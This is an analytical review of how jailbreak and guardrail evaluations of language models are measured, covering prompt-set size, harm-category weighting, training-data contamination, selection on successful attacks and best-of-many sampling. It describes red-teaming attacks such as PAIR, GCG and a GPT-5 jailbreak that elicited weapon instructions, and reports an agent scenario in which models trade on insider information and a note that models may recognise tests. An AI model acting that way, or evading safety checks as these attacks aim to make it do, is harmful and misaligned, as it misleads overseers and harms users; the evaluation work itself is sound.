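Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small and inconsistent prompt sets are slowing progress in the field. The common jailbreak sets are already small, and researchers often use only part of them. Beyer and colleagues cite studies that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and say that many studies explain poorly or not at all how they selected their prompts. Even with 150 prompts, a result of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%.

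Using a subset saves resources in one study but can create more work for the next. A researcher who wants a fair comparison with an attack tested on an unusual subset may have to rerun that attack, and every other attack in the comparison, on a common set. Beyer and colleagues recommend using full sets where possible. Where that would take too many resources, they want the creators of new sets to define a small official subset, or researchers to agree on consistent rules for choosing one.

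One of their examples also involves o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI researchers had reported that o1 was better than existing models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts from a chart and tested the two claims separately:

| Public set | What counts as correct | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (313 prompts) | Resisting a harmful request | 274 | 247 | 0.004 |
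| XSTest (250 prompts) | Answering a harmless request that looks harmful | 232 | 222 | 0.12 |

The second difference isn't statistically significant, so the public sets alone don't support the full claim. The first depends on the judge, since the models scored 92% and 90% when people checked the StrongREJECT results, and the p-value rose to 0.38. Beyer and colleagues still accept OpenAI's overall finding because the company had also used larger internal sets.

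The tests were unpaired, although both models had faced the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 failed on 18 prompts and Claude on 28. If Claude also failed on every prompt that o1 failed on, only Claude's other 10 failures would separate the models, and a paired test would give a p-value of 0.002. If the models never failed on the same prompt, the split would be 28 to 18, with a p-value of about 0.18. The published totals are consistent with either case, so results for each prompt might have settled whether the models differ without a larger prompt set.

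The main argument for small sets is that attacks can take a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues estimate that PAIR can require 60 responses from each of three models for every base prompt, and GCG, with its default settings, requires 256,000 passes through the target model. Small sets can also be enough to show that one attack is much stronger than another. On the 50 AdvBench prompts against GPT-4, TAP succeeded 90% of the time and PAIR 60%, and the 95% intervals (78–97% and 45–74%) don't overlap. Fifty prompts are too few, however, to rank models whose rates differ by ten points.

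### How the mix of harms changes the overall rate

A larger sample doesn't help if two testers want to measure different mixtures of harm. The overall ASR is an average of the category rates, weighted by each category's share of the prompts. In this invented example, two testers attack the same target and get identical rates in every category.

| Category | Success rate for both testers | Tester A: successes / prompts | Tester B: successes / prompts |
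|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 80% | 40 / 50 | 20 / 25 |
| Fraud | 60% | 18 / 30 | 15 / 25 |
| Self-harm | 40% | 4 / 10 | 10 / 25 |
| Weapons | 20% | 2 / 10 | 5 / 25 |
| **Overall ASR** | | **64%** | **50%** |

Neither tester has made a mistake. Tester A's set might suit a bank that worries mostly about hacking and fraud, while Tester B gives each harm equal weight. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would make both figures more precise, but they would still differ.

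The weights can also change which model looks safer. Suppose a second target has success rates of 60% for hacking, fraud and self-harm, and 40% for weapons. Tester A would report 58% and Tester B would report 55%, so the second target would look safer than the first in A's test but less safe in B's. A ranking can flip like this only if each model is stronger in some categories, and de Sá, de Senna and colleagues note in *UnifiedBench* that the pattern of weaknesses across categories differs substantially between model families.

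Two studies of new attacks found large differences between categories within AdvBench. *HauntAttack* (2025) sorts all 520 prompts into seven groups and reports the highest average success rates for cyberattacks, misinformation and fraud, while models were more resistant on self-harm. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) uses eight groups and finds very high rates for cybercrime and privacy violations on most models, but lower rates for violence, drugs and public safety. With attacks like these, a prompt set that leans towards hacking and fraud will tend to have a higher success rate than one that leans towards physical harm.

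Public prompt sets weight harms very differently. JailbreakBench gives its ten categories equal weight, while copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench's text requests. AdvBench's mix depends on what a language model happened to write. Combining sets doesn't remove the imbalance. UnifiedBench merges prompts from all three and keeps all 520 from AdvBench, duplicates included, so AdvBench accounts for 64% of its 810 prompts.

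Tests by Ma and colleagues show the effect of these weights. Their random sample of 50 HarmBench prompts included 13 copyright requests. Across a series of merged models, GCG raised the ASR by 17 points on the full sample and by 25 points without the copyright requests. Reporting only the first figure would understate how much the attack helped with the other harms.

Publishing a rate for each category lets readers apply their own weights, but the categories need clear definitions. Mazeika and colleagues put illegal drugs in the same HarmBench category as chemical and biological weapons. They put encouraging self-harm under harassment and assisting suicide under illegal activities. A buyer worried about self-harm would have to check two categories, both of which also cover other topics.

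Each category also needs enough prompts. In the random sample that Ma and colleagues drew, "general harm" had only three. If an attack succeeded on all three, the 95% interval would run from 29% to 100%. Even with ten prompts per category, as in JailbreakBench, a 50% success rate would have an interval of 19% to 81%. Cisco published a breakdown by category for its DeepSeek test, but a random draw of 50 prompts would also leave some categories with only a few. A tester who wants to compare categories can draw a fixed, larger number of prompts from each one, then weight the results to get an overall rate.

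## How published prompts reach training data, and what that does to the score

A large and well-balanced prompt set can still give a misleading attack success rate (ASR) if the developer trained the target on the same prompts. Contamination is the presence of test prompts, or close copies, in the training data of the model or guardrail under test. The main public sets have been online for years, so anyone who trained a model in that time could have included them, deliberately or not.

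Contamination raises the score on an exam-style benchmark because the model can memorise the answers. A harmful request has no answer key, so what the model learns from it depends on the text that comes with it, and contamination can raise or lower the ASR.

### Routes into training data

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Web crawlers collect public prompt sets from code repositories, papers and blog posts. Developers often remove benchmark text before training, but they may not look for safety prompts. For example, *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pretraining dataset, reports a search of about 62 million documents for text from nine benchmarks, all of which test knowledge or reasoning. The search found matches in 243 documents. The benchmark report *Gate AI* (2026) says that public sets of prompt injections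 (instructions that try to hijack a model) "almost certainly appear" in the pretraining data of modern detectors, but it offers no measurement.

Training on a bare list of harmful requests should hardly change the attack success rate (ASR), because the list contains little that would teach a model to refuse or comply. The surrounding text matters more, since a page that shows a request followed by a refusal could make refusals more likely, while a transcript of a successful jailbreak could make them less likely. JailbreakBench's archive of attack prompts and responses could supply both kinds of example.

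Safety training has a more predictable effect. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing such requests. If the requests come from a public set, the ASR on that set falls. Because the model learns something general, the ASR should also fall on new requests, but probably by less.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, give an example of how uneven the general part can be. As a comparison for their own training method, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a public set of harmful prompts paired with refusals and attacked it with JailbreakBench prompts. The success rate of the PAIR attack fell from 47.0% to 4.7%, but that of an attack that disguises the request as a coding task rose from 35.0% to 45.5%, and it also rose on a second model. With 100 base prompts and one training run per model, those rises could be chance, but the training gave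 no visible protection against the disguise. Llama also refused 23.9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 10.9%, so part of the improvement came from refusing more requests in general.

The same public prompts can be used both to build a method and to test it, even when researchers check for overlap. Chua and colleagues checked that their test prompts did not overlap with their training data. But their method also uses 300 AdvBench prompts to locate patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to harmfulness and refusal, and 18 of JailbreakBench's 100 prompts come from AdvBench. If the 300 were a random draw from AdvBench's 520, they would include about ten of the 18. This overlap can't explain much of the fall in Llama's average ASR from 43.0% to 9.2%, because ten prompts in a hundred could account for at most ten points.

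Guardrails are the most exposed to contamination, because developers train them on prompts labelled safe or unsafe, and public prompt sets already include those labels. A guardrail trained on a test prompt is more likely to block it, which lowers the attack success rate (ASR) of any system behind that guardrail.

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, checked their own guardrail's training data for overlap with the test prompts. They had already flagged a rival guardrail from Nvidia because its training data partly derived from Aegis-2.0, one of the sets in their comparison. Their own training data overlapped with 21.3% of the Aegis-2.0 test prompts, 10.0% of the S-Eval jailbreak set, and at least 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection set.

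The overlap had little effect on the scores. When Oblakov and colleagues removed 199 exact matches from the 1,964 Aegis-2.0 prompts, the guardrail's F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. The guardrail had therefore done about as well on prompts it had trained on as on the others. On S-Eval, they dropped the category containing all the overlap, and the share of attacks caught fell from 80.6% to 78.4%.

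These results show that a prompt can be in the training data without the model memorising it. The guardrail has only 0.6 billion parameters and trained on 464,092 examples, so it may have retained little about any one of them. But removing prompts from the test can't undo what the guardrail learned from them about similar prompts. It caught 99.9% of attacks in the Russian set whichever items Oblakov and colleagues removed, but they still reject that figure as an independent estimate of its performance on new attacks.

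| Route | ASR on the published prompts | ASR on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on the prompts alone | Probably little change | Probably little change |
| Pretraining on prompts with harmful answers | May rise | May rise, probably by less |
| Pretraining on prompts with refusals | May fall | May fall, probably by less |
| Safety training on the prompts | Falls | Usually falls by less |
| Guardrail training on the prompts | Falls if the guardrail learns them | Usually falls by less |

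A target that has learned to refuse known wordings really is safer against those wordings. The error comes from treating its ASR as an estimate for other requests. If a share c of the prompt set is contaminated, then

ASR = c × (rate on contaminated prompts) + (1 − c) × (rate on the rest)

Suppose an attack works on 30% of requests that are new to the target but only 5% of contaminated ones. If 60% of the set is contaminated, the ASR is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. Someone who writes their own requests would succeed 30% of the time, twice the measured rate.

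Contamination probably affects the baseline most, because the tester sends the baseline prompts in their published wording. An attack that rewrites those prompts may produce text the target wasn't trained on. The attack then appears to add more than it would with new prompts, as also happens when the base prompts are overtly worded.

### Ten guardrails and 145 new prompts

The largest reported gap between public and new prompts comes from Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Young, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, had ten guardrails classify 1,445 prompts as ones to refuse or allow, of which 1,300 were public and 145 were written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy (85.3%), but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57.2 points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B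 dropped only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

Young suggests that the guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts, but concedes that the study can't prove it. Differences in style or in the guardrails' abilities could also produce the gap.

The sources in Young's table add up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated 1,445. The harmful prompts add up to 935, as stated, but the harmless ones add up to 610, not the stated 510. The accuracy figures fit 510, so the table probably overcounts one of the harmless sources by 100.

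Young describes the public group as coming from three collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests. Together these supply only 800 harmful prompts, so the other 500 of the group's 1,300 prompts must be harmless, and most or all of those are ordinary conversations. The new group has 135 harmful prompts and ten harmless ones. A guardrail that allowed everything would score 38% on the public group and 7% on the new one, a gap of more than 30 points without any contamination.

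Young also gives each guardrail's accuracy on all the harmful prompts combined, so the scores can be estimated without the harmless prompts. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guardrail | Public, as reported | New, as reported | Public, harmful only | New, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
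| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop survives the correction. LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported drop of 26 points disappears, because that guardrail allowed nearly everything and the harmless conversations had raised its public score. Young's finding that every model did substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too broad. (The comparison also covers nine guardrails, not all ten.)

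Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young calls the best at generalising, scores about the same on old and new prompts because it catches only half the harmful ones in each group. It also mishandled about a third of the harmless prompts. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. A small gap between old and new prompts doesn't make a model good if both scores are poor.

### Whether style explains the drop

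Qwen3Guard's gap of at least 53 points still needs explaining. The new prompts are mostly harder to recognise as harmful, since Young set many of them in plausible professional situations, such as a vendor asking how to get into a client's database. One of Young's examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guardrail might well be right to let it through. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that Young expected to work.

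The results for the public prompts also count against contamination as a full explanation of the scores. Across all the guardrails, the error rate was between 8.9% and 27.8% for the JailbreakBench categories but 56.9% for jailbreaks collected from the web in 2022 and 2023, even though these older jailbreaks had had more time to reach training data. The error rate for new prompts presented as research was 76.6%, so the two kinds of public prompt differed more from each other than the older jailbreaks did from these new prompts.

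*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much a dataset's style can raise a classifier's score even when the training and test sets share no prompts. Fomin, who works at the AI security vendor Zenity, used 18 datasets to train simple classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. In the usual test, which sets aside some prompts from every dataset, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the probability that a classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. When Fomin instead left one whole dataset out of training at a time and tested on that, the AUC fell to 0.912.

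The classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts and 42.8% of HarmBench prompts, each time without having trained on the set being tested. Fomin checked for duplicates across datasets and found no shared malicious prompts. Llama's pretraining data may have included both sets, but the 48-point difference did not come from training the classifier on the test prompts. A gap nearly as large as Qwen3Guard's can therefore arise without the guardrail memorising anything.

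Fomin's results also suggest that excluding a test's exact prompts from training is not enough to make the test independent. The classifier's catch rate on AdvBench and HarmBench prompts fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both sets were left out of training, because training on one had made the other's prompts easier to catch. A guardrail developer could therefore exclude every HarmBench prompt, train on AdvBench, and still get a better HarmBench score than the guardrail would get on less familiar requests.

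Contamination may still have helped Qwen3Guard. Young's comparison can't show how much, because the new prompts differ from the public ones in style and difficulty as well as in age.

### One insider-trading scenario and 200 rewrites

The Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, found a case where publishing a test might have made models look less safe. In *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, Libert and Henselmans (2026) tested a scenario that Jérémy Scheurer and others published in November 2023. The model acts as a trading agent for a company under financial pressure and receives a tip about a secret merger. It should refuse to trade on the tip.

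The Aithos team wrote 200 variants of the scenario, 50 each that were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. They ran every variant 100 times on each model and recorded the violation rate, the share of runs in which the model traded on the tip. Llama 3.3 traded on the tip in over 85% of runs with the exact published prompt but in 1% with the much shorter variants, according to *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, the team's short account. Qwen 3's rate fell from about 31% to close to zero, and Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade.

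Libert and Henselmans suggest that exposure to the published scenario may have given newer models a narrow blind spot. This is plausible because a model trained on a description of an AI system committing insider trading could learn to imitate that behavior. But their comparison between 85% and 1% is weak evidence for this, because the prompts differ greatly in length.

For Llama 3.3, length or something that goes with it explains much of the difference. Aithos' full write-up, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, reports high violation rates for variants of similar or greater length, though these rates varied more and were lower on average than the original's. One passage puts the rate for much longer variants near zero, but the detailed results contradict it. A much shorter version may also lose details that push a model towards the trade. Scheurer's team had found that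 the pressure on the agent and the risk of getting caught both affect its decision.

Qwen 3's violation rate did not simply rise with prompt length, since it was low again for the much longer variants. But the model violated the rule about as often on rewrites of similar length as on the original. This could mean that it had learned a loose version of the scenario, but it gives no sign that the exact published wording matters.

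Some older models serve as a control. Claude Haiku 3, for example, also did worst near the published prompt, though Aithos believes that its training data predated publication. The team attributes this to the original's length, structure and framing, which happen to combine in a way that brings out bad behaviour. If the prompt can have this effect on models that never trained on the scenario, it can have the same effect on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3. Scheurer's team had also published a scenario that made GPT-4 misbehave, so many rewrites would probably be less effective, even on a model that had never seen the original.

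An earlier Aithos experiment gives further reason to doubt that the published wording is special. *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior* changed only the company's name in the scenario and ran each version 300 times. Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in 77.3% of runs with the original name, 43.0% with one replacement and 88.3% with another. An unpublished version had a higher violation rate than the published one, and chance would not easily explain the difference.

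The study gives good reason not to judge a model by one prompt, published or not. It doesn't establish that publication caused the failures, and because it tested only one scenario, it couldn't show how often this happens.

### Searching the training data

A developer who has the training data can search it for test prompts. The usual method is to split each text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and look for runs that appear in both the test and the training data.

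The result of an n-gram overlap check depends on n, the number of consecutive words that must match. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared a guardrail's training data with two agent-safety benchmarks, using runs of 1 to 13 words. Short runs often matched because they consist of common phrases, while runs of 10 or more words never matched. This is good evidence against verbatim copying of long passages. But a 13-word search can't detect a copied 12-word prompt, and many requests in the public sets are single short sentences.

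The search also misses items that have been reworded or translated. Oblakov and colleagues found at least 27.1% overlap for their Russian prompt-injection set but 0.07% for the English version of the same items. Their search didn't match text across languages, so the lower figure doesn't show that the English items were new to the guardrail.

Looser matching catches more copies but removes useful data. An early rule from Oblakov and colleagues matched four-character runs and would have deleted 92–96% of the candidate training examples. A stricter near-match rule later removed too many harmless examples on the same topics as harmful ones. The guardrail needed those harmless examples to learn the difference.

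Comparing embeddings, as in the search for near-duplicates, can catch paraphrases. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for AI agents, matched each test instruction to its closest training example and measured their similarity. At least 99.7% of the test instructions scored below 0.90. Tool descriptions were more alike, so the paper retrained the guardrail without the training examples that had similar tools and found no systematic loss of performance.

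Retraining is stronger evidence than deleting test items because it shows what the guardrail can do without training on the suspect data. But retraining a large model is expensive, and only the developer can do it.

### Looking for signs of memory from outside

Vendors and other outsiders usually have only the finished model. A membership test tries to infer from the model's word probabilities whether a text was in its training data. One simple version measures how surprising the text is to the model:

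average surprise = −(1/T) × Σ log p(word t, given the words before it), with t running from 1 to T

Models tend to assign higher probability to text from their training data than to similar new text, but it's hard to decide what counts as similar. AdvBench prompts are short and formulaic, so a model may predict one easily after training on its near-duplicates or just on a lot of plain English instructions. Many commercial models also don't provide the probabilities needed to test for this.

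A more careful version uses the order of a published list. If a model has never trained on the file, the published order should be no more predictable than a random shuffle of the same prompts. The probability that the published order would be more predictable than all of 99 random shuffles by luck is 1 in 100. The test would miss prompts that reached the training data one at a time or in a shuffled copy, because the model could not have learned the published order from them.

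Testers can also give a model the first half of a prompt and ask for the rest. An exact continuation is strong evidence of memorisation if the prompt is long and unusual, but weak evidence if the prompt is short and its ending predictable, since the model could guess it. Failure to continue a prompt is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it, because a safety-trained model may refuse to complete a harmful request that it has memorised. Even an exact continuation doesn't show whether the developer taught the model to refuse that request.

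Paraphrase comparison is more relevant to a buyer because it tests for an effect on the score. If the ASR is much lower on the published wording than on equivalent rewrites, the target may have learned to refuse that wording. But rewording a prompt can also change the ASR without any contamination, as the Aithos experiment with company names shows. Testers therefore need many rewrites of many prompts, and ideally a model trained before the prompts were published to show how the wordings compare without contamination.

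Some authors add a canary string, a long random code, to a dataset's files when they publish it. Developers can then search their training data for the code and discard any document that contains it. Outsiders can ask a model to complete the code, and a model that does so almost certainly trained on a document containing it.

Canary strings work only if developers look for them and every copy of the prompts includes one. Scheurer's dataset had a canary string, but anyone quoting the scenario in an article could have left it out. Checking whether a model can reproduce the string doesn't establish whether it trained on the prompts, because it may have learned the string from a page that discussed the dataset without including them, or trained on the prompts and still be unable to reproduce the string.

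### Separating memory from difficulty

In a better experiment, one group of people would write a large set of prompts to the same instructions and remove the near-duplicates before publishing any. They would then publish a randomly chosen half and keep the other half secret. Neither half should be harder on average, because the split is random.

Later, the authors run both halves on models trained after publication, with the same attack and judge. They also run them on models trained before publication, as a check on any difference in difficulty that arose by chance. The effect specific to the published wordings is

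effect = (held-out ASR − published ASR, newer model) − (held-out ASR − published ASR, older model)

Here is an invented result:

| Target | Published half | Held-out half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained before publication | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| Model trained after publication | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

The effect is 15 − 2 = 13 points. The ASR fell by 30 points on the published half and by 17 on the held-out half. The 17-point drop shared by both halves reflects a general improvement or something else that affects both. The other 13 points suggest that the newer model learned the published prompts in particular.

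The experiment needs a lot of prompts. With 100 in each half, and treating the four rates as independent, the 95% margin of error on the effect is about 17 points, so the result could be chance. With 400 in each half, it is about nine points. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt could reduce the number needed. Testers must also keep the held-out half from anyone who might train on it, which is difficult when they have to send it to a company's model.

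Young's study had no such match between old and new prompts, and the Aithos study had rewrites of only one scenario. Oblakov and colleagues came closer by reserving 156 Russian dialogues before developing their guardrail and testing the finished version on them once. It missed 9.0% of the harmful requests, against 11.4% in one of the sets used during development, so it showed no sign of performing worse on new requests.

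The false-alarm rate on harmless replies was 56.3% in the reserved set and 4.3% in the development set. The reserved replies continue role-play from jailbreak attempts, and Oblakov and colleagues think this unusual style is a plausible cause of the higher rate. The same team wrote both sets, but this evidently wasn't enough to make them comparable. A random split of one collection would have avoided the problem.

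### When a prompt looks like a test

A model could also refuse a prompt it never trained on because the prompt resembles a safety test. Most requests in the public sets are short and blunt, and a model trained on many of them could learn to refuse requests because of that style. The ASR would then be low on new prompts in the same style and higher on the messages that real attackers write. Splitting one set at random would not reveal this, because the held-out half would have the same style as the published half.

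Fomin's experiments show that at least one model's internal activity contains enough information to identify which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier using features from Llama-3.1-8B's activity did this with 96.6% accuracy. Some datasets are easy to tell apart because they consist of emails or include tool calls, so the figure may be lower for AdvBench and the datasets most closely related to it. The features that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify harm. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activity that were most useful for identifying datasets, the detector's accuracy fell by 1.75 points, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

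This doesn't show that Llama recognises a test or behaves differently because of one, because Fomin trained separate classifiers on its activity and did not measure its refusals. To test for an effect on behaviour, a tester could write each harmful request twice, once in the style of a public set and once in the style of an ordinary user message, keeping the harmful purpose equally plain. A lower ASR for the benchmark style would suggest that the format affects the model's responses. The tester could also search the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, though a mention doesn't prove that the answer changed, and the model may not mention every test that affects its answer.

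Models with web access might also find the prompt set online during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites research on this problem under the name "search-time data contamination". A model that found the prompt it had been given on the HarmBench page would have good evidence that it was being tested, even if its developer had removed every copy from the training data.

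## Choosing or reporting prompts because they worked

A tester who knows which prompts have already beaten a model can raise the attack success rate (ASR) by using or reporting only those. This is selection on success, and it takes four main forms in jailbreak testing:

- A vendor shows one jailbreak that worked and leaves out the attempts that failed.
- A vendor builds its prompt set from attacks that succeeded in earlier tests.
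- A tester makes many attempts with each prompt and counts the prompt as broken if any of them works.
- A tester adjusts an attack until it does well on certain prompts, then scores it on the same prompts.

All of these practices make the ASR a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed in general, even though each has legitimate uses and none involves a false verdict.

### What happens when the successes run again

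Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, suppose 100 succeed 60% of the time and the other 900 succeed 5% of the time. A tester who sends each prompt once should get about 60 successes from the 100 more effective prompts and 45 from the rest, or 105 in all.

| What the tester reports | Calculation | ASR |
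|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts | 105 / 1,000 | 10.5% |
| Only the 105 that worked | 105 / 105 | 100% |
| The same 105, sent again | (60 × 0.6 + 45 × 0.05) / 105 | about 36% |

The rate falls on the second run because 45 of the 105 prompts had only a 5% chance of working and worked the first time by luck. A tester could keep only the prompts that work twice in a row. About 38 would remain, and they would succeed about 57% of the time on a third try. Repeated checks therefore remove the lucky prompts, but the resulting rate is even further from the 10.5% for the whole set.

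This drop can make a useless guardrail look effective. Suppose a vendor collects the 105 successful prompts, installs a guardrail that does nothing, and sends the prompts again. About 67 will fail, so the vendor could report that its guardrail stopped 64% of known jailbreaks. Rerunning the prompts without the guardrail would reveal the mistake, because about as many would fail.

Selecting prompts because they failed understates the ASR. The 895 prompts that failed on the first run have a first-run ASR of 0% by construction, but about 7.5% of them would succeed on a second run.

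### One success without the failures

NeuralTrust published its GPT-5 jailbreak on 8 August 2025, a day after the model's release. Jordà (2025), in *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*, described a successful attack on the gpt-5-chat version. NeuralTrust got the model to explain how to make an incendiary weapon, according to SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise*. The company called this a "proof-of-concept" and mentioned "controlled trials", but the article gives neither the number of trials nor a success rate.

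Those numbers matter because an attack with a one-in-a-thousand success rate has a 63% chance of working at least once in a thousand tries, and the transcript of that success could look just like one from an attack that works every time. NeuralTrust needed only about a day, which gives some indication of the effort involved. SPLX's test, covered in the same SecurityWeek article, did come with a rough number of scenarios.

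A large number of successes can mislead in the same way if a report omits the number of attempts. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models acting as agents. They succeeded 8,648 times in more than 272,000 attempts, an overall success rate of about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were evenly divided among the models, about 100 attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. A vendor could fill a long report with those successes without mentioning that the model had the lowest attack success rate in the contest.

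The successful prompts may also be variations of the same attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warned that a larger set of attacks can consist of one attack repeated many times, and reported that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack. A report of successes should therefore include the number of attempts and some check for near-duplicates.

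### Prompt banks made from past successes

Many vendors save the attacks that work and use them to test other models. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme, adds a probe to its scanner after validating a jailbreak. At an early stage, the scanner had more than 450 probes and ranked models by how many still worked. OpenAI's o4-mini ranked first, with six. This method is efficient for checking whether known attacks still work, but it can't show how often a new attack would succeed, because every probe has already succeeded somewhere.

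Such a bank can also distort a ranking. Suppose models A and B are equally resistant. Each has 100 weak prompts out of 1,000, with the same success rates as before, but A's weak prompts are unrelated to B's. A tester collects the 105 prompts that worked on A and sends them to both models.

| Model | ASR on all 1,000 prompts | ASR on the prompts that worked on A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5% | about 36% |
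| B | 10.5% | about 10.5% |

A now looks more than three times as vulnerable as B. If the two models were vulnerable to exactly the same prompts, both would score about 36% and the bias would disappear. Real models share some weaknesses, so the bias will usually fall between these two cases.

The models used to collect the prompts are at a disadvantage against any model that joins the test later. A newer model can look safer just because nobody searched for prompts that work on it. The bias can also go the other way, because a developer who receives the successful prompts can train its next model to refuse them.

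Bazinska and colleagues partly addressed this problem by choosing Lakera's attacks by their average scores across seven models, so a lucky success on one model was not enough for an attack to be chosen. This should reduce the bias among those seven, though it may still favour models that were not in the game.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

Cisco's May 2026 study uses a prompt bank that its researchers built partly from strong attacks. Conley and Chang sent each of the 15 models 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the models in 1,456 conversations. All the models were closed, meaning their developers don't release the weights, and none had a custom system prompt.

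| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, multi-turn attacks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
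| Five Claude models | 2.19–3.64% | 11.16–16.20% | |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other two models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, had multi-turn rates of 12.18% and 12.61%.

Conley and Chang's main conclusion is that a model's result on single prompts does not reliably predict its result in a longer exchange. The table supports this for Cisco's two sets of attacks. GPT-5.4 did far better than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts and far worse in the multi-turn test.

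But the results for the three Nova models suggest that the choice of attacks explains part of the difference. A multi-turn attack should be able to do at least as well as a single prompt on the same request, because the attacker could send the best single prompt and stop there. Yet Nova Lite's rate was almost 35 points lower in the multi-turn test. The requests may have been harder, or the multi-turn attackers may not have tried the wording that works on Nova models.

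Average success rates for the multi-turn strategies ranged only from 20.04% to 29.89%. Within each strategy, however, the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points, so the model mattered much more than the strategy. For single prompts, the most successful content types were hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) and specialised advice (23.18%).

These rates depend on how Cisco's team chose the prompts. The team included prompts with a high attack success rate and deliberately chose some challenging ones for sensitive subjects such as violence and self-harm. Conley and Chang warn against reading the rates as real-world prevalence, particularly for those subjects, and add that the prompt bank may over-represent attacks that are easy to write as prompts. Few vendors explain the limits of their prompts so clearly, and readers who quote the rates without the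 warning claim more than the study does.

The warning is about the level of the rates, but selection could also affect the ranking. Conley and Chang don't name the models on which the "high-ASR" prompts had high success rates. If those were earlier Nova or Grok models, the bank could be biased against their successors. If they were unrelated to any of the 15 models, the bias would be small. Cisco points out that every model was tested with the same prompt banks in the same system, which is necessary for a fair comparison but doesn't remove this bias.

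Selection is unlikely to explain the largest gaps between models. In the invented example, it made one of two equally vulnerable models look about 3.5 times as vulnerable as the other, whereas Nova Micro's single-prompt rate is about 30 times that of Claude Opus 4.5. The order of closely ranked models is much less certain. Six models had multi-turn rates between 11.16% and 13.53%, and with about 466 attacks per model, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

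Conley and Chang propose that developers fix the most successful templates and topics first, then measure again. They also want further tests of the worst templates to separate lasting weaknesses from chance, because the top of any long list of noisy results will include some that ranked high by luck, like the 45 prompts in the first example.

### Counting any success in many attempts

If each attempt on a prompt has the same independent probability p of success, then the probability that at least one of K attempts works is

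1 − (1 − p)^K

A prompt with a 5% chance of success on one try has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. In the invented set of 1,000 prompts, 20 tries each would produce at least one success for nearly all of the 100 weak spots and about 577 of the other 900 prompts. The tester could then report an ASR of 68% instead of 10.5% for the same prompts and model.

The best-of-392 rate that Chouldechova and colleagues objected to came from Huang and others, who introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. It leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. Huang's team reported an attack success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. But their method took eight responses at each of 49 settings, giving each prompt 392 chances to succeed, while GCG got one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each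 try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

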